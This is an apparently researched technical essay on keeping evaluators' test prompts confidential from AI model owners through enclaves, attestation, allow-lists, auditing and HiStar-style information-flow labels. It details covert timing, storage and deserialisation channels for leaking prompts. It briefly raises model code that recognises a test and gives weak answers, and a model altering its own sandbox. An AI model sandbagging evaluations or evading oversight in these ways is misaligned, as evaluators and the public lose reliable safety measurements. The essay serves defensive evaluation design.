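# Confining secret inference code so that it can read test inputs but not send them out

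## What confining secret inference code means

Companies that build large language models mostly let outsiders use them through a network interface. The company keeps the model's weights, which are the numbers that training produced, and the inference code, which is the software that turns a prompt into an answer, on its own machines. When an outside evaluator, such as a government safety institute or a non-profit auditor, tests a model this way, the company receives every prompt in plain text.

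Evaluators have reasons to keep test inputs from developers. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, give two that concern test sets. A prompt that ends up in training data is no longer a test of whether the model can handle something new, and some prompts, such as those about cyberattacks, may contain dangerous information. Some developers promise certain customers to keep no record of what they send, but the customers cannot check. This is why the makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, tested OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private" set of tasks and withheld the fully private set.

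The model owner, who holds the weights and the inference code, also has secrets that competitors would like to have. Bucknall and colleagues call it a mutual privacy problem when each side needs information that the other wants to keep secret. Here, an evaluator needs to know what the code does with the prompts, but the owner does not want outsiders to read the code.

One option is to put both secrets on a single machine. The owner loads the weights and code, the evaluator loads the prompts, and results leave only through an interface both parties have agreed on. This requires confinement, which means preventing the code from passing on what it reads by any other route. Confinement has to work even for code the evaluator has never seen.

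### Why an enclave does not settle it

An enclave is a hardware-protected area of a computer whose memory the machine's operator cannot read. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP are server processor features that create confidential virtual machines, enclaves that hold a whole virtual machine with its own operating system. The processor encrypts everything the enclave keeps in memory. It creates the key when the enclave starts, destroys it when the enclave stops and never gives it to any software.

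The evaluator also needs to know what is running inside the enclave, and can check this through attestation, a hardware-signed statement of which software the enclave has loaded. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026), an account of a live test on a Google model, describes the steps. Before each layer of software starts, the layer beneath it computes its hash, a short number that changes if any bit of the file changes. The processor puts the hashes in a report and signs it with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. The report includes a random number supplied by the evaluator, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new. It also includes a public key that the enclave generated at start-up, which the evaluator can use to encrypt the prompts for that enclave alone. Before sending anything, the evaluator compares every hash with its expected value.

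The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. It includes the processor's firmware, the operating system and the application. A flaw in any layer can undo the protection the others provide.

The weak point is the comparison of hashes, because a hash identifies a file but doesn't show what the file does. For open software, anyone can compile the public source with a reproducible build, which gives identical bits every time, and check that the hash of the result matches the one in the report. Without a reproducible build, as Trask and colleagues point out, a user can tell that the enclave is running some fixed software but not which. Secret inference code has no public source to compile, so the evaluator learns only that the enclave holds the same unreadable file today as yesterday, and a file that copies every prompt to the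 owner would pass the same check.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) avoids this difficulty by keeping the owner's secrets out of the enclave program. Its reference design calls for a generic loader whose source all parties can audit, with the weights and the model's architecture supplied as encrypted data. This is simpler where it is possible, but the code an owner uses to sample tokens, schedule requests or compute attention may also be a trade secret.

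*Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), by the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, suggests how secret programs can be loaded. The processor cannot start from encrypted code, so whatever runs first is readable. That small public program can then fetch more code from encrypted storage and restrict what that code can do. This makes confinement possible, because the evaluator can read and attest the software that imposes the restrictions without reading the rest.

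Enclaves slow inference even before any confinement is added. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead of their set-up below 5%, a figure that goes back to a 2023 Nvidia article. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports larger slowdowns. At fixed request rates, users waited about 21% longer for answers from the small model Mistral-7B and about 27–30% longer with the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B.

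### Lampson's confinement problem

The underlying problem is much older than enclaves. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how to stop a service from passing a customer's data to the service's owner when someone else wrote the service, possibly as a proprietary program. Here the evaluator is the customer and the inference code is the service. Lampson wanted a method that would keep any program from leaking data while confined, even if some programs stopped working, for example by crashing when they tried to escape.

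Lampson also explained that leaks deserve special attention because they usually leave no trace, whereas a service that computes wrong results leaves the customer with those results as evidence.

The service has some obvious ways to leak data. It can write a file in its owner's directory, send a message to a process its owner controls, or remember the data until its owner next calls it. Lampson classed such routes as storage channels, meaning anything the service can write and an outsider can later read. Some storage channels are hard to recognise. For example, an operating system may forbid anyone to open a file for reading while somebody else has it open for writing. The service opens a file or leaves it closed, and the owner's program learns one bit by trying to open the same file and noting whether it gets an error. With two more files as signals for "bit ready" and "bit received", the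 service can send a stream of bits, although it has permission only to read.

Legitimate channels are outputs that the service is supposed to produce. Lampson's example is the bill, which the service's owner has to see. The service can encode information in the amount billed. In an evaluation, it could do the same with a usage report, an error code or the final score. Lampson estimates that a strict format for the bill cuts the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but eliminating it takes much more work.

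A covert channel sends information through something not meant for communication. For example, a service can alternate between heavy computing and heavy disk use, and another program on the same machine can read the pattern from changes in its own speed. Such a channel is noisy, but error-correcting codes can get a message through as long as the effect is not zero, though possibly at a very low rate. An unintentional leak of this kind is usually called a side channel.

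Lampson's first rule is that a confined program must be memoryless, keeping nothing from one call to the next. It should also call no other program unless that program is confined or the customer trusts it. For legitimate and covert channels he proposed masking, in which the customer decides in advance what goes into them and the operating system enforces the decision by slowing the program down or adding pointless disk reads. On an inference server, masking might mean padding shorter answers so that every answer has the same length and takes as long as the longest. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in 1975 that storage and legitimate channels can be closed with little loss of efficiency, but that closing the covert ones seems to impose an unreasonable performance penalty. Lampson had already mentioned the less demanding alternative of accepting some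 leakage and bounding its rate.

### Noninterference, and the score as an exception to it

A list of channels is never certain to be complete, so it helps to have a definition that does not depend on one. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer supplied it in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982) under the name noninterference. Sabelfeld and Myers (2003), in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, put the idea compactly: varying the secret input must not vary the public output. For an evaluation, let C be the owner's code, w the weights, and x and x′ any two test sets of the same size. Let View stand for everything the owner can observe. Confinement is complete if, for every C the owner might supply,

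View(C, w, x) = View(C, w, x′)

The condition mentions size because the running time alone would tend to reveal it, and letting the owner know the number and length of the prompts is easier than hiding them. If the model samples its output at random, the equation must hold between probabilities, so each thing the owner might observe must be as likely under x as under x′.

Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, gives a more general version for a machine on which several parties act. Take any sequence of actions α, followed by an action a that one party performs. Then

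test(α, a) = test(purge(α, dom(a)), a)

Here dom(a) is the party performing a, test is the output that party gets back, and purge deletes from the sequence every action by parties who must not influence that party. If a is the owner's action, the owner must get the same output as if the evaluator had never used the machine. This is stricter than the condition on test sets, since the owner could not tell that an evaluation had taken place. Rushby also shows that checking certain conditions on single steps of the machine is enough, which makes a formal proof practical for a real system.

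Watching a program run cannot establish noninterference. Sabelfeld and Myers show this with a program that sets a public variable to 0, then changes it to 1 only if a secret bit is 1. When the secret bit is 0, the program writes nothing after reading it, so a monitor has no suspicious action to catch. Yet anyone who sees the 0 learns the secret. Confidentiality therefore depends on all the runs a program could make. It also depends on what the observer can measure. Sabelfeld and Myers give the example of power consumption, which matters for smart cards because they draw power from a terminal that may be hostile.

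Full noninterference is usually stricter than the parties want, because the owner expects to learn how the model did. A deliberate, authorised release of secret information is called declassification. *Declassification*, by Sabelfeld and Sands, gives the example of publishing the average of a secret list of salaries, which might also leak individual salaries. To let the owner learn only the final score, we can weaken noninterference to require that the owner's view be the same whenever x and x′ lead to the same score.

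Unlike in the salary example, the secret code here produces the answers that determine the score. On a test of 500 questions, code that can find most of the right answers can also get chosen questions wrong, so that the total encodes something in the prompts. With 501 possible scores, that is just under nine bits a run. The condition permits this because the owner still sees only the score. Sabelfeld and Sands describe the same weakness with credit cards, where a rule that each purchase may reveal at most four digits fails if the attacker can ask for different digits each time. A policy therefore has to specify who controls the release and when it happens, as well as what it contains. For an evaluator, that means keeping the scoring program out of the owner's control, rounding the score, and limiting how many times the owner can have the test repeated.

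### Who hosts the machine

What the owner can observe depends heavily on where the machine is. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that an attacker controls everything outside the enclave, and the enclave's messages pass through programs on the host. Encryption hides the contents of these messages from the host, but not when each one passes or roughly how long it is.

A hostile host can see more than that. ANSSI lists published attacks in which the host ran an enclave one instruction at a time, read the processor's performance counters, or tracked which pages of memory the enclave touched. Chip vendors do not claim to prevent some of these attacks, or any physical attacks on the hardware. ANSSI concludes that the technology does not protect data against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks, and advises anyone worried about such attacks to use a provider they trust or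 their own hardware.

An owner who is also the host is therefore the hardest case for the evaluator. Most of the attacks on ANSSI's list assume that the program is honest and that the attacker must reconstruct its secrets from faint traces. Here the owner wrote the program, so it can touch one page of memory for a 0 and another for a 1 while the owner's software outside records the sequence. The owner controls both ends of this covert channel, and hiding the contents of memory does not block it.

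If the evaluator hosts, most of that difficulty goes away. The traces end up with a party that already has the prompts, and the evaluator can cut the owner's connection once the weights and code have arrived. The risk moves to the owner, whose weights are now on a machine the evaluator hosts, protected only by the enclave. Owners have been reluctant to accept this. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator who has received a frontier model's weights unencrypted to keep a benchmark private, though an enclave would at least keep them encrypted.

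As a compromise, a third party, usually a cloud company, can host the enclave. The owner then sees only its own connection to the enclave, unless the cloud company helps it see more. Trask and colleagues say that the party that launches and pays for the enclave has only the power to switch it off. That is true of a customer renting a machine, but the company that runs the physical computer has all the powers on ANSSI's list. It also tends to supply some of the software inside a confidential virtual machine, such as the firmware that starts it. ANSSI found in 2025 that no cloud offering let the customer verify the whole chain from that firmware upwards. The cloud company may also own the model, as in the 2026 test, where Google's own cloud hosted the Google model.

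### The parts of a serving stack

The code to be confined is the whole serving stack, meaning all the software that turns a prompt into an answer. The table lists what this includes in vLLM, for example, a widely used open-source inference server. It is based on vLLM's *Architecture Overview* and Gordic's walk through a single request in *Inside vLLM*. In the table, a GPU kernel is a program that runs on the graphics processor.

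| Part | Runs on | Work |
|---|---|---|
| API server | CPU | Receives requests, turns text into tokens (the word pieces a model works with), streams answers back |
| Scheduler and cache manager | CPU | Chooses which requests run in each step and assigns them blocks of GPU memory |
| Worker, one process per GPU | CPU | Loads the weights, copies inputs to the GPU, launches GPU kernels |
| Forward pass and sampling | GPU | GPU kernels compute the model's layers and pick the next token |
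| Output processing | CPU | Turns tokens back into text and decides when an answer is finished |

A server with four GPUs that share one copy of the model runs six processes, and one with eight GPUs and four copies runs seventeen. These processes communicate through sockets, which programs also use to reach a network. Forbidding all sockets would stop the server from working, so a confinement mechanism has to distinguish internal traffic from external traffic.

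Some ordinary speed-ups conflict with Lampson's rule that a confined program must be memoryless, even when nobody means any harm. As the server reads a prompt, it stores intermediate results for each token in GPU memory, and vLLM by default keeps them after the request has finished. If a later prompt begins with the same words, the server reuses the stored results and answers sooner. An owner who could send prompts to the same server might therefore learn from a quick reply that the evaluator's prompts began the same way. This reuse can be turned off, but an evaluator who hasn't read the code cannot be sure that it is off. It is safer to let nobody else use the server and to destroy the enclave after the run.

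Speculative decoding causes a subtler leak. A small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all at once, so predictable text comes out faster than surprising text. The timing therefore depends on the content of the answer, even if the code was not designed to leak anything.

The GPU needs separate treatment because prompts and weights must leave the CPU to reach it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe accelerators, such as Nvidia's H100, that can receive encrypted data and decrypt it only in their own protected memory. They also describe designs that connect an ordinary accelerator to an enclave on the CPU, where data travels between the two unencrypted and some attacks remain possible. Neither design restricts what a GPU kernel does once it is running, and one risk they list is an extra program on the accelerator that reads confidential memory. A mechanism that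 inspects only CPU instructions can detect the command that launches a GPU kernel but not what the kernel then does. If all the GPU's results must return through the CPU, a guard there still controls the obvious way out, although a GPU kernel, like any other program, can leak data by varying its running time.

### What confinement does not show

Even if all of this works and the owner learns only the score, the evaluator does not know whether the model in the enclave is the one the owner offers to the public. Bucknall and colleagues point out that an owner may be tempted to test one version and offer customers another, because the qualities that sell a model can differ from those that help it in an audit. They suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier that would reveal nothing else about the model. Attestation could help if the public service also ran in an enclave and reported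 the same hash of the weights. The owner could still change the sampling method or the safety filters around those weights.

Confinement also does not show that the code answers honestly. Between 2009 and 2015 Volkswagen sold cars whose software recognised an emissions test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the running time of the engine and the air pressure, and kept the exhaust controls fully working only during the test. Bucknall and colleagues use the case to argue for keeping test methods private. Confinement serves that purpose, because an owner who has never seen the questions cannot train a model on them. But the code inside the enclave reads every question, and running in an enclave is a fair sign that it is being tested. It could refuse to answer, or give weak answers to questions about dangerous abilities.

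Lampson set this problem aside as having no general technical solution short of certifying the program, and took comfort in the evidence that wrong outputs leave. That evidence is less useful to an evaluator. A customer can check a payroll by adding up the figures again, but an evaluator who gets a poor answer to a question about pathogens has nothing to compare it with, because the test was meant to find out how much the model knows.

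## The 2026 double-blind tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite

On 27 August 2026 Google DeepMind and four partners announced two tests in which outside evaluators ran private prompts on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside an enclave. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) presents these as the first tests of a proprietary, frontier-class model in which the evaluator could not see the weights and the owner could not see the prompts. Google had released the model to developers in July 2025 as the fastest and cheapest of its family, so these weights were not Google's most valuable.

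### Who took part and what each side received

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) ran the first test. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, launched the non-profit in January 2026. The prompts came from a reserve set that no model had ever processed, which the AI benchmarking consortium MLCommons keeps for its safety benchmark AILuminate. They are meant to elicit help with weapons, cyberattacks and violent crime, as well as hate speech and encouragement of self-harm. The Singapore AI Safety Institute then ran the second test, using its own private prompts to check for content that would be harmful in Singapore's context.

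AVERI encrypted its prompts and decrypted the model's answers, and its own staff graded them. The parties submitted and approved their code through PySyft, software developed by the non-profit OpenMined. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google saw neither prompts nor responses in either test. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) adds that AVERI gave Google a confidential report, mostly qualitative with a few small-scale figures, and that nobody published a score.

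AVERI's staff decided what Google would read about the results. This made the agreed interface tighter than an automatic score, in which the code could hide a message.

The enclave was a confidential virtual machine on Google Cloud, with Intel's TDX protecting the CPU's memory and a single Nvidia H100 running in confidential mode. It ran Google Cloud's Confidential Space, which supplies a locked-down operating system. PySyft, Nvidia's attestation software and Google's libraries for Gemini ran on top of that. Google's model server communicated through Unix domain sockets, which connect programs on the same machine.

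### How the parties approved the code

Trask and colleagues describe the procedure that PySyft supports:

1. One party starts the enclave and pays for it. At this point it holds an operating system, drivers and PySyft, but nobody's secrets.
2. Each party asks the enclave for a signed hash of its software and checks it.
3. If the two sides' programs have to fit together closely, each uploads a mock version of its model or benchmark, which the other can use while writing code. With a standard interface they can skip this.
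4. Each party uploads its real data and code, blacking out any parts of the code it wants to hide. The parties also choose who will receive the result.
5. Each party downloads the other's redacted code, together with a signed statement from a program called syft-restrict that the blacked-out parts call only functions on an agreed allow-list.
6. When both parties have approved, the enclave runs the code and releases the result to the chosen recipients.

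OpenMined had tried an earlier form of this in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes an enclave on Microsoft's cloud that combined AMD's SEV-SNP with an H100. GPT-2, an old open model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, stood in for the institute's confidential tests. The participants, all on one call, took 28 minutes and 3 seconds to write, approve and run the computation. Moving data and computing took 71 seconds of that.

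In the 2024 trial, both organisations read everything that ran, including the model's architecture, so the problem of hidden code did not arise. The designers left hiding the architecture for later. Neither organisation had a real secret to protect, so OpenMined counts the trial as a step towards double-blind evaluation and the 2026 tests as the first examples.

### The argument for accepting hidden code

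In the 2026 paper, Trask and colleagues start from a classic puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their fortunes. They can agree on a short public program, check that an enclave is running it, and each send it the size of their fortune. The program returns the answer and deletes the numbers. This works because both millionaires can read the program. In an evaluation, however, the model owner keeps its inference code secret, and the evaluator may want to hide its grading code too.

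Their solution depends on the fact that programs consist of smaller functions, which consist of smaller ones still. Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. If we break secret code into small enough pieces, the pieces are no longer secret. A model written entirely in PyTorch or JAX, two public machine-learning libraries, is a series of calls to public functions, and the owner's secret lies in how it arranges them.
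2. People can sort these public functions into those that use the network and those that only compute, and put only the second kind on the allow-list. Functions that write data to a place from which it would leave the enclave stay off the list too.
3. The enclave can verify that the redacted code calls only functions on the list.
4. Code that calls only functions that send nothing out sends nothing out itself.

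The evaluator can therefore approve the redacted code without reading it. This argument is attractive because nobody has to work out what the secret code is for, but each step has problems with some ordinary software.

The claim about small pieces is hardest to apply to a proprietary GPU kernel. Suppose a company has written its own kernel for attention, the operation that lets a model relate each word to earlier ones. In the Python code, this kernel appears as a single call to a function that isn't on anyone's list, and its contents are the trade secret. We could divide the kernel further, into public machine instructions, but then we could no longer tell from a piece's name whether it is safe. An instruction that stores a number in memory might be saving an intermediate result or copying a prompt to a place where another program will send it out. A checker would also have to examine the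 memory addresses, as tools that check compiled programs do for CPU code.

Functions that write files are harder to sort into safe and unsafe. PyTorch's function for saving a tensor, the block of numbers a model computes on, writes to whatever path the caller gives it. On Linux that path may lead to an ordinary file, a folder on another machine or a channel to another program, so whether the function is safe depends on what the hidden code passes to it. Even writing to an ordinary file can leak a little information if the host supplies the disk, because the host can see when each write happens and how big it is.

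The simplest remedy is to leave every file-writing function off the allow-list, since a model server can produce answers without writing files. Another is to check each write as it happens. *safepyrun* (Howard, 2026), a tool for running Python code written by language models, combines an allow-list with a second layer that stops code from using the network, starting other programs or writing outside approved directories. The second layer doesn't apply inside functions the user has marked as trusted, so carelessly trusting one function can still defeat it.

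Deserialising data, or turning a stored file back into objects a program can use, could get around the check on which functions the code calls. A model server has to load its weights, and developers have often stored weights in Python's pickle format, which can contain instructions to call functions. Python carries out those instructions while loading the file. If the allow-list includes a pickle loader, syft-restrict could find nothing wrong in the redacted code even though the weights file, which the evaluator cannot read either, calls a function that opens a network connection. The only loaders on the list should be for formats that hold nothing but numbers. The list should also exclude functions that run text as code, and the checker should reject any code that works out a function's name only when it runs.

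Attestation would not reveal such behaviour, because the hashes describe the software as it was when it loaded. Trask and colleagues speculate that if an advanced model tried to change its own test harness or sandbox, the hash would stop matching and the machine would halt. But they also warn that an administrator who could log in to an enclave might change its code after the enclave had issued a signed hash. A program inside the enclave that gained the same rights could do so too.

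Running time undermines the last step, even if everybody has followed the rules so far. Matrix multiplication is among the most harmless functions, and all inference code needs it. But hidden code could multiply two matrices once if the next bit of a prompt is 0 and a thousand times if it is 1. Every call would be on the allow-list and none would send anything, but anyone who could watch the machine's workload could read the bits. If this channel carried ten bits a second, it would carry 36,000 bits in an hour, or about 4,500 characters of text, enough for some 45 prompts of 100 characters each. The allow-list governs which actions a program takes, but noninterference, the standard set out earlier, also requires that the actions look the same to the owner whatever the prompts contain.

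The checker could forbid hidden code from making choices that depend on the prompts, but language models make one such choice in every answer, because they stop when they produce an end marker. The evaluator would therefore also have to impose the masking that Lampson proposed and pad every answer to the same length. In larger models that run on many GPUs, the pattern of messages between processors is another source of timing information, which the 2024 account by Trask and colleagues lists as an unsolved problem.

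An allow-list would still be worth having if it were combined with a strict checker, a safe loader and a ban on file writing. It would remove the direct ways of sending out a whole test set quickly and leave an owner who wanted to cheat with slow, noisy channels. This would work only if the allow-list covered all of the hidden code.

### What protected AVERI's prompts in practice

Google did not meet that condition because running Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite entirely on layers from open-source libraries was too big an engineering job for the project. It kept some of its proprietary implementations, so, as Trask and colleagues put it, "not all code could be inspected or allowlisted". They report that AVERI knew this and accepted the set-up. They do not say how much code was left out or what it did, or whether the Singapore institute made the same decision.

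Functions in the same process share memory and permissions, so a single unchecked function can read the prompts and do anything else the process is permitted to do. An allow-list that covers most of the code therefore doesn't give most of the protection. Only a restriction outside the process could limit an unchecked function. The table shows what the remaining protections could do about one.

| Protection | What it stops | What a hostile unchecked function could still do |
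|---|---|---|
| Encrypting prompts for the enclave | Google reading them on the way in | Read them once the enclave has decrypted them |
| Encrypted CPU and GPU memory | The host reading prompts from memory | Send them out itself, or signal them through timing |
| Attestation and approval by both parties | Google replacing the code after approval | Leak data from within the approved version |
| The allow-list and AVERI's reading of the visible code | Direct leaks from the code they cover | Everything, since they don't cover it |
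| Sending the answers to AVERI alone | Google reading the answers as results | Copy the answers out by another route |
| Closing the enclave after the run | The code keeping prompts for a later user | Send them out before the end |

The setup lacks a barrier that would stop an unchecked function from using the network. Trask and colleagues say that applications in an enclave need to have their outbound messaging removed or constrained, but they describe no such restriction around the Gemini server. The server used Unix domain sockets, so it could do its work without the network, but this does not show that the operating system would have refused it a connection. The machine had to be online to receive prompts and return answers. Approving the code is not a substitute for a barrier. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-31220* (2026), PySyft versions up to 0.9.5, which are older than the one in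 these tests, ran approved code inside the server process without proper isolation.

AVERI was therefore relying largely on Google's honesty, and on whatever the parties had agreed in writing, to keep Google's unchecked code from leaking the prompts. Attestation adds some accountability, because the hash would tie Google to one exact version of the code if somebody later discovered a leak. Isaac and colleagues' claim that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts" is well supported for an engineer or administrator trying to look in from outside, but it is an assumption about the code that Google itself put inside.

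The assumption was probably reasonable for these tests. Google had little to gain from stealing a few safety prompts for a cheap model that was already on sale, and a lot to lose if anyone found out. The set-up also guards against carelessness, which may be the more common problem, because a temporary enclave keeps prompts out of most of the company's usual logs. But a forgotten line in an unchecked function that reports errors to a central server could still leak a prompt accidentally. An evaluator testing an unreleased flagship model with prompts about biological weapons would take a much bigger risk by relying on the same evidence.

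Evaluators have to trust that the Confidential Space operating system file matches its published source, because each build takes private signing keys as an input and so is not reproducible. Google does publish the expected hash values, and outsiders have validated the build process.

Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report. Elsewhere in the paper, Trask and colleagues describe a procedure in which every participant checks the report, so nobody needs to trust a central service. In the 2024 trial, Microsoft and Nvidia ran the verification, and neither was the model owner or the evaluator, whereas in 2026 Google was the model owner, cloud host and verifier. Trask and colleagues' general argument for enclaves is that cheating would require the cloud provider and the chip maker to collude. That is less reassuring when the cloud provider owns the model and helps to decide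 whether the report is genuine.

### Hiring an auditor to read the code

An auditor could also read the secret code under a confidentiality agreement and tell the evaluator only whether it leaks test inputs. This would work for the proprietary GPU kernels and custom functions that an allow-list cannot handle. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes a related practice, in which outside auditors check attestations against published source code.

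Two large companies have already commissioned confidential reviews of systems with a similar aim. Google's Private AI Compute sends data from people's phones to Google's models in the cloud, and is meant to prevent anyone at Google from seeing that data. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang et al., 2025) describes the review that Google commissioned from the security firm NCC Group. Ten consultants spent 100 person-days on it: 21 on the architecture, 20 on encryption and attestation, 44 on selected components and 15 on the public report.

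The consultants read the whole codebase of the server that receives users' requests. They covered the component that runs the model only through the architecture review and checks on its connections and crash settings. The platform based on AMD's SEV-SNP, on which the enclaves depend, was out of scope. The scope included the rules that control which outbound messages the system may send, which are the closest thing here to confinement.

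The consultants rated their most notable findings as low risk or hard to exploit. One was a timing leak that might reveal which user had sent a request. They also noted that the system did not pad messages, so an observer could infer the length of a request and its answer.

The consultants had to take Google's word on several points. They lacked permission to inspect the deployment systems directly, so Google shared a screen and crashed three programs to show that no copy of their memory was saved. According to Google's documentation, only those three programs handle raw user data, but the consultants could not feasibly confirm this. They concluded that Google had robustly limited the risk of exposure unless "Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so". Google had asked for protection against rogue employees, which may be enough for a phone user. But an evaluator who wants to keep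 a test from the model owner needs protection against the whole company, which the conclusion does not cover.

The second example is WhatsApp's private inference, which uses enclaves, also called trusted execution environments (TEEs), to let Meta's models summarise messages that Meta is not supposed to read. Six consultants from the security firm Trail of Bits spent 12 engineer-weeks in February 2025 reviewing the design, infrastructure and code (*Meta WhatsApp Private Processing*, 2025). They found 28 issues, eight of them of high severity (Trail of Bits, *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*).

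Comparing hashes would not have revealed several of the serious flaws. The enclave loaded some settings after the processor had computed the hash, and a Meta insider could have used one of them to make the system load malicious code while the attestation still looked correct. The hash also left out the tables that tell the operating system what hardware is present, so a hostile host could have invented a device with permission to read the enclave's memory. Attestation reports also included nothing to show they were new, so an attacker who had broken into one enclave could have reused its report and keys to impersonate it indefinitely.

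Before launch, Meta fully fixed 16 of the issues, partly fixed four, and left eight minor ones unfixed with a written justification. Outsiders still could not fully reproduce the software image. The problem with late-loaded settings also matters for the Gemini tests, because their enclave received keys and security settings along with the weights during start-up. Trask and colleagues do not say whether the attestation covered them.

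NCC Group reviewed the same WhatsApp system separately, spending 115 person-days (NCC Group, 2025) and reporting 21 findings (heise online, *Writing Help*). Experienced reviewers evidently find real problems, but neither list of findings proves that no problems remain. The reviewers were also looking mostly for mistakes. An owner who wanted to leak prompts could disguise the leak as an optimisation that makes some answers faster than others, and even a careful reader might not be able to tell.

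Auditor independence is another difficulty, since Google and Meta chose and hired the firms that reviewed them. According to MINT Research, Brundage has suggested a rule that the audited company pay the auditor but not choose it. AVERI took no payment for the Gemini test, although it accepts free model access from Google DeepMind and several other developers.

A review also covers only the version of the code that the auditor read. Attestation could help the evaluator check that the enclave is running that version. The auditor would compile the secret source, compute the hash and give only the hash to the evaluator, who would look for it in the enclave's report. Trask and colleagues suggest that users could let an auditor they trust rebuild public software, and the same method could have covered Google's proprietary functions. The evaluator would still need a new review whenever the owner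 changed the code. If a small public program confined the secret code instead, the evaluator could read that program once and reuse it with later versions of the code.

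## HiStar: tracking secrets through an operating system

HiStar is a research operating system that lets a program short enough to read in full confine a large program that nobody has read. Zeldovich, Boyd-Wickizer and colleagues at Stanford and UCLA presented it in 2006 in *Making Information Flow Explicit in HiStar*. HiStar's kernel, the core through which all other programs reach files, memory and the network, attaches a label to everything it manages. The label records whose secrets a file or program contains or has read, and the kernel uses it to decide where data may go.

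The best-known example is a virus scanner, which must read a user's private files but has no reason to send them anywhere. The scanner, the open-source ClamAV, had over 40,000 lines of code, and its developers must update it quickly when new viruses appear. A careful user has to choose between an outdated scanner and one that nobody has audited. An evaluator has a similar problem with inference code that the owner can change between tests.

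On Linux, a malicious scanner could connect to the internet itself, trick the mail program into sending the files, or use the debugging tools to take over another running program. It could also leave a copy of the files in the shared temporary folder. The scanner's update program, which needs the network, could then pick up the copy and hide it in the content, order or timing of its update requests. Running the scanner under a separate account in a closed-off folder blocks some of these routes but may break the scanner by hiding files it needs.

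### Labels and the flow rule

In a 2011 revision of the paper, Zeldovich, Boyd-Wickizer and colleagues (2011) use a simpler kind of label, which is easier to explain. A label is a set of categories, and each category stands for one kind of secret, such as Bob's private files. Data may flow from A to B only if B's label includes every secrecy category on A's label:

L(A) ⊆ L(B)

The network's label is empty, because anything sent there could reach anyone. Three rules follow for a process, which is a running program:

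1. To read a secret file, a process must first ask the kernel to add the file's categories to its own label. The process is then tainted.
2. A tainted process can write only to places that have all the categories on its label. It must also have permission to read the place it writes to, because a write usually reveals something about its target, such as whether it is full.
3. Any process can create a new category, which it then owns. The kernel ignores the categories a process owns when it checks that process's reads and writes, so an owner can read a secret and pass it somewhere less restricted. This is how HiStar handles declassification.

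If a process owns the set of categories O, the check becomes L(A) − O ⊆ L(B) − O. Owning one category gives no power over any other, and HiStar has no administrator account that owns them all. Because the flow rule is transitive, the kernel can check each step separately without tracing every route a secret might take. HiStar also has integrity categories, which work in the opposite direction and control who may change data.

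### The scanner's run, object by object

Bob's files have a category b. The trusted program, *wrap*, is 110 lines long and starts with Bob's privileges, so it owns b. It creates a new category v and a private temporary folder, then starts the scanner with v already on its label. It gives the scanner ownership of b so the scanner can read Bob's files. The table translates the 2006 design's labels into the simpler notation and leaves out integrity categories.

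| Object | Secrecy label | Owns | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's files | {b} | | The scanner can read them but not change them |
| Scanner | {v} | b | It can pass results only to places with v on their label, or to *wrap* |
| Helper programs | {v} | b | They start with the scanner's taint and face the same limits |
| Private temporary folder | {b, v} | | The scanner and its helpers can use it; the update program cannot read it |
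| Virus database | {} | | The scanner can read it but cannot hide a message in it |
| Update program | {} | | It can use the network and replace the database, but cannot read Bob's files |
| Network | {} | | The scanner cannot send anything to it |
| *wrap* | {} | b, v | It reads the scanner's verdict and shows it on Bob's terminal |

Category b alone would not confine the scanner, because the scanner and Bob's command shell both own b, and any owner can release the data. Only *wrap* owns v, so if something the scanner read reaches the update program, *wrap* must have allowed it. This holds even if a compromised update replaces the scanner with different code, because *wrap* gives the new code the same label.

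HiStar also limits how much taint a process may take on. Without that limit, the update program could taint itself with b and read Bob's files. The taint would stop it from using the network openly, but it could still try to leak the files slowly through a covert channel.

### How much code to trust, and what it costs

Besides *wrap*, Bob has to trust the kernel, which had 15,200 lines of C and 150 lines of assembly in 2006 and about 20,000 lines in total by 2011. He does not have to trust the library that makes HiStar look like Unix to ordinary programs. It runs inside each program under that program's label, so an attacker who exploits a bug in it can do only what the program could already do.

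Zeldovich and colleagues compared HiStar with Linux and OpenBSD on identical machines:

| Task | HiStar | Linux | OpenBSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan a 100 MB file | 18.7 s | 18.7 s | 21.2 s |
| The same scan under *wrap* | 18.7 s | n/a | n/a |
| Download 100 MB | 9.1 s | 9.0 s | 9.0 s |
| Compile the HiStar kernel | 6.2 s | 4.7 s | 6.0 s |
| Start and finish a trivial program | 1.35 ms | 0.18 ms | 0.18 ms |

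Confining the scanner added no measurable time, presumably because it mostly computes and seldom calls the kernel. Starting a program took over seven times as long on HiStar as on Linux, partly because it needed 317 kernel calls instead of nine. An inference server starts its processes once and then computes for hours, so it probably behaves more like the scanner. But nobody ran a GPU workload on HiStar, and these figures come from a 2.4 GHz desktop processor of the time.

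### The same diagram for an evaluation

In an evaluation, the prompts correspond to Bob's files, the serving stack to the scanner, and a short program inside the enclave to *wrap*. The evaluator has read this program. It decrypts the prompts, creates a category e for them, and is the only program that can release anything with e on its label.

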